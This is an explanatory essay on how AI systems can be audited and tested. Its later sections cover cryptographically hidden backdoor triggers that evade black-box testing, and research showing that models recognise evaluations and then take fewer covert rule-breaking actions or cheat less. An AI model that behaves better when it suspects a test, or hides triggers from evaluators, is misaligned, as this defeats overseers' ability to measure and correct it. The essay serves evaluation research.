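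New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144 of 2021, requires evidence only about outputs. Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each group by sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the results, but the law does not set a minimum ratio.

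This sort of rule works the same way for a neural network and a ten-line program, does not require vendors to reveal secrets, and can expose a disparity that nobody intended. But the averages can hide unfair treatment. Suppose a tool selects 40% of the men who apply for a job. Half the women applying have taken a career break, and the tool selects 20% of them and 60% of the other women. It selects 40% of women overall, so the ratio is 1. A more detailed audit could find the problem, but only if the auditor thought to check for career breaks. Reading the tool's rules or training data might suggest that check. The required ratios also do not measure whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

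### When European authorities may look inside

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators inspect source code only as a last resort. It classes systems used in areas such as hiring and education as high-risk, and gives national authorities full access to these systems' documentation and training and test data, as far as their work requires it. Under the version of the law in the European Commission's *Article 74*, dated 27 July 2026, authorities can see the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have either exhausted testing and checks based on the developer's data and documents or found them insufficient.

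The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law delayed them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products covered by safety laws, such as medical devices. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, also lets the Commission's AI Office use the power to request source code when it supervises certain systems, including those built by the company that made the underlying general-purpose model.

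Putting code last protects trade secrets and may save authorities a lot of unproductive reading, but they may not realise their tests are insufficient. The tester of the date program saw only correct answers for 2026 and would have had little reason to ask for its code. Documentation could alert the tester if it recorded the rule about two-digit years. The provision on source code also does not mention a neural network's weights.

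The Act gives the Commission broader powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate such a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lists what the Commission may request, including source code, weights and the ability to inspect and change a model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and for more. It can also make the developer turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. It has been able to request access since 2 August 2026.

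Companies can also follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), they should have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find evaluators despite reasonable efforts. The code is open to interpretation on how much access those outsiders should get. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises it as promising them adequate access, for example to activations and gradients. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, takes the same list of examples to describe access for a developer's own evaluators.

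The code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) therefore proposes three levels of access and matches them to the code's three standards for appropriate access.

| Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
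| Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | Best practice |
| Grey-box | Substantial | A large improvement in abilities | State of the art |
| White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results | More innovative |

They also count time as part of access. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. With so little time, evaluators can hardly repeat a surprising result, let alone design a new test to explain it.

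### Proposals for deeper access

In May 2026 Apollo and AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, argued that black-box testing was no longer adequate for judging whether people might lose control of an AI system. Their reason is evaluation awareness: a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, as Apollo has found in its own experiments. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes three proposals:

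1. Outside evaluators should at least be able to read a model's full written reasoning, see its activations, train it further and test versions with fewer safeguards.
2. If a company suppresses a model's internal signs of recognising a test during its own evaluations, outsiders should be able to do the same.
3. Outsiders should get access equivalent to whatever the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they do not need it or that an alternative works as well.

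Apollo sells evaluations and has worked with all the leading AI companies, so it would probably benefit from rules that required more thorough evaluations. Its evidence about evaluation awareness still deserves attention, and other researchers can check it. Its first proposal would raise the standard considerably by making the ability to train a model part of the minimum level of access. Four months earlier, Charnock and colleagues had placed that ability in their highest level.

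The third proposal doesn't require anyone to write a list of techniques that will soon be out of date. It also makes it harder for a company to call a method useful in its own safety report and unnecessary for anyone else. But a company could avoid sharing a kind of access by not using it in its own evaluations, which would make everyone's evidence worse. A fixed minimum, as in the first proposal, would limit the damage.

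Charnock and colleagues take seriously developers' objections about trade secrets, security and expense. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another, and one who has a version without safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack. Setting up secure access takes skilled employees away from other work, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

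Many of these risks are manageable. Evaluators can run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and that financial auditors routinely handle confidential information under contracts and professional rules. They also suggest that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on secrets, because competitors regularly try to hire them. However, nobody has yet designed a remote-access system that allows every useful analysis while making it impossible to reconstruct the weights.

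The expense is harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the costs, since companies often volunteer for outside evaluations. But this shows only that companies find the present, mostly shallow evaluations worthwhile. They might not volunteer for a month of white-box testing, particularly if it could uncover faults that would lead to bad publicity or lawsuits.

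## What a finite record of outputs can establish

Arguments about access to algorithms and code would matter much less if hospitals and regulators could learn everything they needed by running enough ordinary tests. The number of tests they would need depends on how rare failures must be and how closely the tests resemble real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and a tester tries n inputs that she picks at random. If the tests are independent, the chance that the program passes all of them is

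(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests. A tester who sees 300 passes can therefore be fairly confident that her program fails less often than that, because one that bad would get through fewer than one time in 20. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To find the bound for any number of tests, they set the expression above equal to 0.05 and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the answer is very close to

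3/n

After 3,000 passes the bound is 0.1%, and after 30,000 it is 0.01%. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

A program that has passed 300 tests may never fail, so the bound is not an estimate of its failure rate. The chance that the failure rate is below 1% depends on both the test results and what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so the bound does not mean that this chance is 95%. If she started out thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the chance would be close to 95%.

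The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that the tester notices every failure and that the program stays the same. If a hospital tests a program on 300 scans from only 30 patients, and the program tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the scans amount to something closer to 30 independent tests, and the bound is nearly 10%. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. When a developer updates the program, the count of tests, strictly speaking, starts again from zero.

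A finite record of outputs is good enough for many uses. A hospital that can tolerate one error in 1,000 needs 3,000 cases with known answers, which a large hospital may already have. Such a record is much less reassuring for systems that millions of people use. If a chatbot passes a million tests without a dangerous answer and then answers a billion questions, the tests cannot rule out 3,000 dangerous answers.

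### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has one of the most demanding targets, generally no more than one catastrophic failure of a critical system in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to about 340 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to have separate teams write several programs for the same job and run them side by side. Suppose each of three programs fails in one hour out of 1,000. If they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and testing each program for 3,000 hours would be enough to check its own failure rate.

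But programs may fail together because some situations are hard for all of them. If the other two also fail in one out of every 100 hours in which the first fails, all three will fail together once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times too often. Butler and Finelli pointed to an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Engineers could test the three programs together, but confirming that they fail together only once in a billion hours would again take three billion hours.

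Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone knows nothing about a program's failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. After the program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

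A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 99% chance of running for another ten hours, a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion.

Someone with good reasons to expect the program to be reliable could be more optimistic, but testing would add little to those reasons. Suppose engineers who have studied the design think there is a 90% chance that it has no dangerous fault and a 10% chance that it has a fault causing one failure every 100 million hours. After 10,000 hours of successful testing, the chance of the fault falls from 10% to 9.999%. If the suspected fault caused a failure every 1,000 hours instead, the same test would all but rule it out. Testing is very good at ruling out frequent failures, but confidence about the rarest ones has to come from sources other than testing.

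Littlewood and Strigini concluded that inspection could not supply that confidence either, because even all the evidence together, including evidence about a program's structure and how well its developers had worked, could not show that complex software met such a target. Regulators approve flight software largely by checking how developers specified, wrote and tested it, without calculating a failure rate. People who rely on a system like this are accepting engineers' judgment that the remaining risk is small, without anyone having measured it in advance.

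### When use differs from testing

The 3/n bound assumes that the inputs in testing come from the same mixture as the inputs in use. If the mixtures differ, but no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use can be at most k times the failure rate in testing, so the bound becomes 3k/n. After 100,000 tests without a failure, a k of 10 gives a bound of 0.03%, which may still be acceptable. A k of 100,000 gives a bound of 300%, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

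Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly a tester can go wrong in the second kind of case. He imagines two models. One is safe, and the other behaves identically except on certain inputs, called triggers, where it does harm. Triggers make up a fraction ε of the inputs in testing and a larger fraction δ of the inputs in use. The loss gap L is the difference between the average harm on triggers and on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester draws m inputs at random from the test mixture, looks at the outputs and estimates the average harm the model will do in use. Whatever method she uses, her expected error for at least one of the two models will be at least

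(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose one input in a million is a trigger in testing, but one in ten is a trigger in use. Suppose also that the loss gap is 1, meaning the unsafe model does the greatest possible harm on every trigger and none otherwise. After 100,000 tests, the expected error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.02.

Even if the model is unsafe, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 tests will not include a trigger, in which case the tester sees exactly what she would have seen from the safe model. The average harm in use is 0 for the safe model and 0.1 for the unsafe one. If she guesses 0, she is right about the safe model and off by 0.1 on the unsafe one. If she guesses 0.05, she is off by 0.05 on both. No guess brings the average of the two errors below 0.05. Allowing for the 10% chance of meeting a trigger lowers this minimum to 0.045, and Srivastava gets half of that because his proof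 uses a looser inequality.

The tests could be very misleading even though the error is only 0.02. After 100,000 passes, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than 0.003%, while the unsafe model would do harm in 10% of uses, over 3,000 times as often. The tester would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one trigger, since the same rule implies that finding something that occurs at a rate of ε takes about 3/ε tests.

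The theorem describes the worst case, and Srivastava says explicitly that it does not show that ordinary trained models behave this way. One of his examples is a self-driving car that developers rarely tested in snow before someone in a snowy region bought it. The theorem's main limitation is that its bound of 0.02 applies only to testers who draw their inputs at random, whereas a tester who thinks of snow can test the car in it.

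Srivastava proves a far weaker result for testers who choose their inputs. With the same trigger rate in testing and the same number of tests, the guaranteed error is only about 0.0000002. To make choosing inputs useless, he has to scatter the triggers so randomly that testers have no clues to where they are. But then the triggers are also rare in use, on average, so the model does little harm. A model is dangerous in this way only if users often encounter triggers that testers cannot find.

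He shows that cryptography makes this possible. Suppose each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only when the second part is the correct key for the first. Whoever controls the environment where the model is used has a secret that lets them produce a key for any input, so they can make any input in use a trigger. A tester without the secret has to guess. If the keys are 128 bits long, each guess has about one chance in 10³⁸ of being right, however cleverly the tester chooses inputs. Someone would have to build this mechanism deliberately, so the result is more about sabotage than accidents, although a model that recognised tests could cause similar trouble without it.

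Srivastava also argues that white-box testing overcomes these limits. He gives the white-box tester a probe, a program that uses the model's internal state to predict whether an input is a trigger. If the probe correctly classifies 95% of triggers and 95% of other inputs, then by his formula about 300,000 inputs from use and the same number from testing would be enough to estimate the average harm to within 0.02 with 95% confidence.

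The comparison is uneven, however, because only the white-box tester is allowed to sample inputs from real use. A black-box tester with the same access could run the model on about 4,600 of these inputs and average the harm, which would be just as accurate and require no probe. She would have a 95% chance of encountering a trigger within the first 29 inputs. The white-box tester could do this too, so in this example the benefit comes from sampling real use rather than from inspecting the model's internals.

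The theorem also assumes that the probe works. People usually train a probe on examples, and someone who has never seen a trigger has no examples to use. Srivastava says that his hidden triggers would defeat several existing detection methods, including some that examine activations or weights. His results are therefore a good reason to monitor systems in use and test them in unusual conditions, but a weaker reason to rely on inspection. Inspection would help most if it could reveal what the triggers were, as reading the date program revealed the number 30.

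### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, hopes to use a model's weights to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in any realistic number of tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a detector that raises an alarm only when a model's output meets all three of its conditions. If each condition holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the chance of an alarm is one in 10¹⁸, and a tester would have to run the model about 10¹⁸ times to see one. Someone who knew the three conditions could instead estimate the probability of each with about a million runs, three million in total, and multiply the results.

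The multiplication is valid only if the conditions are independent. If the same rare situation causes all three, the chance of an alarm is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the product. Butler and Finelli said engineers could not establish this independence by testing. ARC wants to establish it by studying how the model and the detector work.

ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, holds that for any kind of neural network, some method can estimate the network's average output from its weights and a suitable explanation of its structure. The method should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation must be roughly no longer than the list of weights, and the method must never assume that the network behaves similarly on examined and unexamined inputs.

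That last requirement is strict. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and it outputs 1 on all 100 that someone tries. A person using ordinary statistics would conclude that its average output is close to 1. If ARC's method started with an estimate of 0 and had no explanation of the pattern, it would count only the 100 known cases and put the average at about 0.0001. This would be a terrible estimate for most networks. But the method is designed for networks whose good behaviour in tests might be misleading, so it is supposed to change its estimate for the untested inputs only when it has an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

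A good explanation of a system can make tests of it much more informative. For example, a circuit might take 100 bits as input and output 0 or 1, but use only the first ten bits. Someone who knows this can calculate the average output exactly by trying all 1,024 combinations of those ten bits, while someone who doesn't and tries 1,024 random inputs will typically be off by one or two percentage points.

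ARC expects these explanations to be in a formal language and thinks they may be as long and incomprehensible as the network's list of weights, so a computer would have to use them to calculate the estimate. This would not satisfy Rudin, who wants people to be able to find a model's mistakes by reading it. A hospital would have to trust the method that produced the estimate, though it could check that method on failures common enough to count.

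Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied the idea to a very simple case. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain layered networks like the small ones that Liu and Yang used. The researchers took untrained MLPs with random weights and tried to calculate each network's average output over inputs drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

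The average output of a single neural network unit can sometimes be calculated without running it. Suppose a unit multiplies one input by 3 and another by 4, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The unit's average output is therefore exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Someone who estimated the average by running the unit on 100 random pairs of inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

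Later layers are harder because the first layer's outputs no longer follow a bell curve and are related to one another. The algorithm passes a summary of each layer's outputs to the next layer. The simplest summaries include little more than averages and some information about how much the outputs vary. More detailed summaries include how pairs of units vary together, and then how larger groups do, which captures departures from the bell curve. The added detail requires more computation, but in wide networks it makes the answer much more accurate.

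With 256 units in each layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was usually between 10 and 100, and in some cases the method needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of layers, their method beats sampling once the network is wide enough, although the proof covers a somewhat different kind of unit from those in the experiments. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer than sampling on a real computer, because nobody has seriously tried to optimize it.

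The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often one of the network's outputs would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. If that many tests produced no such event, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about one in 1,900. Their algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%.

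An untrained network does nothing useful, so nobody needs to decide whether to rely on one. Training creates patterns in the weights that the algorithm's summary may leave out. ARC says that accurate methods of this kind are difficult to design even for tiny trained networks. It hopes to start with an explanation of the random initial weights and update it after every step of training.

Depth makes it harder to calculate a network's average output from its weights, even when the network is untrained. In 2026 ARC and the competition company AIcrowd offered prizes for better ways to estimate the average output of random networks, and allowed entrants to use sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. A contestant who writes as jamesrahenry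 and finished 133rd out of 311 found that sampling and calculation from the weights performed almost equally well on networks of that shape, and that calculation did better on wider or shallower ones.

For the second phase, which closed in October, AIcrowd switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units, partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. A win for those methods in that phase would be encouraging, but it would not show that they can handle the deeper networks used in the first phase.

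An earlier project, ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, used trained language models with one, two or four layers. The researchers tested methods for estimating the chance that a model would produce a particular word or fragment next, given random text of a certain kind. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would usually not have produced the chosen output even once.

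The most accurate methods used importance sampling. The researchers used gradients calculated from the weights to find inputs that made the output more likely, ran the model on those inputs more often, and corrected for the oversampling. If they made an input 1,000 times too common, they counted it as a thousandth of a case. Methods that extrapolated from the model's activations to rarer events did worse, but still beat ordinary sampling. In this comparison, the weights were most useful for choosing which outputs to observe.

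Importance sampling requires someone to find at least one input that produces the rare output, which is impossible in practice if a cryptographic lock protects it. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by calculating probabilities from the model's structure, which would not require an example. But cryptography may defeat that method too, since most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that someone reading its code learns nothing they could not learn from its outputs. A researcher at ARC argued in 2026 that inspectors would therefore have to watch a model's training and note each new structure as it formed. A hospital that buys a finished model could not do this itself.

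The same researcher at ARC points out that nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. Someone has to collect data on what people ask. Even a perfect method for reading the weights would therefore give the wrong failure rate if it used the wrong mixture of inputs.

### A long record and an unusual road

Driverless taxis, such as Waymo's in American cities, can build up long track records. Suppose a company's cars have driven 300 million miles and had 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Such a large difference over so many miles would be very unlikely to be luck, though the result would depend on how the company chose the human drivers for comparison.

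The record would be less informative about rarer events. If a fleet drove 300 million miles without a death, the rule of three would rule out only rates above one death per 100 million miles. American roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so even that record would barely show that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers.

Now suppose that several of the cars drive into a section of freeway that a construction crew has closed, although they hit nobody.

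These failures would be compatible with the 80% figure, because it is an average over all the miles, and very few of those can have involved a closed freeway. Even if the cars had encountered 30 such closures before and handled every one correctly, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate at closures would have been almost 10%, however many millions of ordinary miles they had also driven. Several cars making the same mistake also shows why counting each car's experience as an independent test can be misleading. The cars run similar software, so if one mishandles a situation, the next may well do the same.

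Someone deciding whether to ride in one of these taxis could reasonably care more about the 80% than about the closure, since a passenger mainly wants to arrive uninjured and human drivers also ignore road closures. A highway authority would want evidence about closures specifically, from staged tests or from a study of how the software recognises them, because a car that enters a closed road could hit people working there.

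Hausman thought a long record made inspection less important except before a new use or after a breakdown. If the company had only recently started using freeways, both exceptions would apply. A regulator could then reasonably keep the cars off freeways until engineers had found the cause, but let them continue on the city streets where they had built most of their record.

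## Whether a system behaves in use as it does under test

The rule of three assumes that a system responds to an input in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars that behaved differently under test. In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. Software in the engine computers detected these tests and ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it ran them much less, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Testing more of the cars in laboratories would only have produced more passes. In the terms of Srivastava's theorem, the trigger was an ordinary drive, which was common in use and never happened in the laboratory.

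### What the road tests and the code revealed

In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which paid for the work, expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. A BMW mostly met the American limit for nitrogen oxides. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests.

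The engineers had observed the same kind of output as the laboratory, under conditions closer to real use, without reading any code. But their measurements could not show why the results differed, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the truth in September 2015, when American regulators were threatening not to approve its next models.

Moritz Contag and colleagues then studied the software itself, and *How They Did It* (2017) describes the conditions it used to recognise a test and what it then changed in the engine. High emissions on one drive could come from a steep hill or a faulty sensor, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason for code that checks for an official test and cuts back the pollution controls when it doesn't find one.

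They also wrote a program to search for such code automatically. They ran it on about 900 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device, the legal term for such a mechanism, in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. They found a different kind of defeat device in software from Fiat Chrysler. Road-testing hundreds of cars with instruments would have cost far more.

Still, the researchers knew what to look for because the road tests had already exposed Volkswagen. If regulators had read the code in 2009, they might have caught the company six years earlier, but they would have had to notice a few conditions that it was hiding in an enormous program. Even after finding the code, someone still has to measure how much a particular car pollutes. When the European Union tightened its approval rules in 2017, it added tests on real roads.

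### How often language models recognise tests

Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas someone at Volkswagen had to decide to detect them. The models can do this because they are good at working out what kind of text they are reading, and many tests look artificial. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests. It also mislabelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Many of these apparently involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

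Other models can also tell tests from real use, though not always as well. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) used 12 models as judges and 13 benchmarks, and reports C statistics above 0.75 for this task.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often this reasoning mentions a test. That count is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of recognition in the activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that used the activations of six models with public weights to tell test prompts from deployment prompts, with C statistics above 0.7. This shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models use it.

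Anthropic made a more direct attempt in 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. An automated auditor put the model in invented situations, such as one where it faced being shut down, and Anthropic discarded those that openly mentioned testing. It then used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, though its output sometimes includes made-up details. Anthropic found signs that the model recognised a test in 7.6% of its turns, usually without saying so, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. Apollo Research reports the rates as 6.5% for unspoken awareness and 0.8% for spoken.

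In one of these situations, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, but the autoencoder's text described a safety evaluation. A sensible person would probably also have suspected a test and refused anyway.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also applies the method to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The table combines those results with the ones for Mythos Preview.

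| Model | What it was doing | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Invented situations in safety audits | 7.6% of turns |
| Mythos Preview | Real coding work at Anthropic | 0.3% of turns |
| Opus 4.6 | A test of whether it does damage while coding | 16% of transcripts |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability | 26% of problems |
| Opus 4.6 | Real coding work at Anthropic | 4% of transcripts |
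| Opus 4.6 | Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in the 16% of cases on the third row. The 4% on the fifth row is only two of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 tests in all. The rate was above 5% on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

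The differences between tests and real use are more trustworthy than the percentages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the text for any of them referred to a test. With 200 points, the rates would presumably have been higher. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, they found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because their sample missed the passages where it did so. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tried a second way of reading the activations, and its results correlated only weakly with those from the first.

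Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, suggest that awareness of being tested is increasing. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also called the rates for Claude Mythos 5 significant and said that the model did not always put its awareness into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, puts the rate at 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview because they count whole transcripts instead of turns, and only those in which a judge connected the awareness to something the model chose to do.

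### Whether recognising a test changes what models do

A model's ability to recognise tests makes it harder to evaluate only if the model behaves differently when it recognises one. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change whether the model recognises a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates presumably differ because researchers can remove this reasoning only from runs that contain it and insert it only into runs that don't. If so, the rate without it was about 24% whether it was absent from the start or the researchers removed it. Inserting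 it had only about half as much effect as removing it, perhaps because reasoning that someone else wrote influences a model less.

How badly this distorts a test depends on how often the model recognises the test as well as on how much its behaviour changes. If *a* is the share of test runs in which it does, then

measured rate = *a* × rate when aware + (1 − *a*) × rate when unaware

o3 misbehaved 13.2% of the time when it recognised a test and 24.2% of the time when it did not. If it recognised a test half the time, the measured rate would be 18.7%, but the rate in use would be 24.2%. Mythos Preview recognised tests 7.6% of the time. Even if it never misbehaved when it recognised a test, the measured rate would be only about 8% too low, so a true rate of 1% would appear as 0.92%.

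That calculation is reassuring only if the model's awareness of being tested is spread evenly across situations. Anthropic found that it was particularly common in some of the situations people worry about most, including those where the model faced shutdown or had a lot of freedom when the stakes were high. If a model recognised 90% of such tests and behaved perfectly whenever it did, a misbehaviour rate of 1% in testing would mean a rate of 10% in use. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's scores in these situations and in others, which is some evidence against such a large effect.

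Anthropic also tested the effect directly, on an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Its researchers suppressed activation patterns they associated with being tested, and compared the results with those from suppressing unrelated patterns. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model complied with harmful requests more often. Deception increased only slightly, and the model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any suppression. Part of the increase may have had nothing to do with tests, because the model may use the same patterns to detect both requests that look like traps and real people's attempts to manipulate it.

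Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six AI models, working as agents on long tasks, handled a warning, restriction or obstacle in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of the Volkswagen case. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its performance substantially, in one direction when that information was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

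The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was measuring. For example, an agent that thinks a test is measuring persistence might work around a restriction it would respect in ordinary work. The test would then make the agent look more dangerous than it is, and a company relying on it might hold back a model that was safe to release.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying result from an informal experiment on a newer model. The experiment used a task that tempts a model to cheat and tested the effect of adding one sentence, which told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the sentence and 7% with it. The sentence made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and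 53% with it.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the sentence told the model both that it was being tested and what the test measured. peralice describes the work as tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. But on most of the other tasks designed to tempt it to cheat, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated even without the sentence, while it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a badly designed scoring system. A developer who looked only at the tempting tasks could easily have concluded that the model was honest.

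Tests of ability can also give distorted results when a model recognises them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of how well it could find obscure facts online and obtained the answers. A correct answer in those cases was not evidence that the model could find the fact.

Developers sometimes know that a test's results are unreliable but not how far off they are. Anthropic said it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of extreme scenarios because the model's output often included statements that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). Similarly, cheema objects that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by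 how much. Readers who know only the 43% figure can't tell how to adjust the other results.

### Tests made from real conversations

People who favour output evidence can respond as the engineers in West Virginia did, by observing the system in conditions closer to real use. One inexpensive way is to rewrite the tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model reword the prompts in 11 tests to sound more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone wanting help identifying a compound they had just made in the lab. After the rewording, signs of awareness were as common or less common in every test, though several of the differences could have been due to chance.

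Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed their use, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the resulting transcripts as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real conversations. Its written reasoning referred to being tested in 0.007% of these transcripts, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests designed to reveal scheming.

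A realistic test is useful only if it predicts what happens in use, and Williams and colleagues also compared the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the replayed conversations with the rates after release. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half from one model to the next. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts predicted it in seven, about as many as expected by chance.

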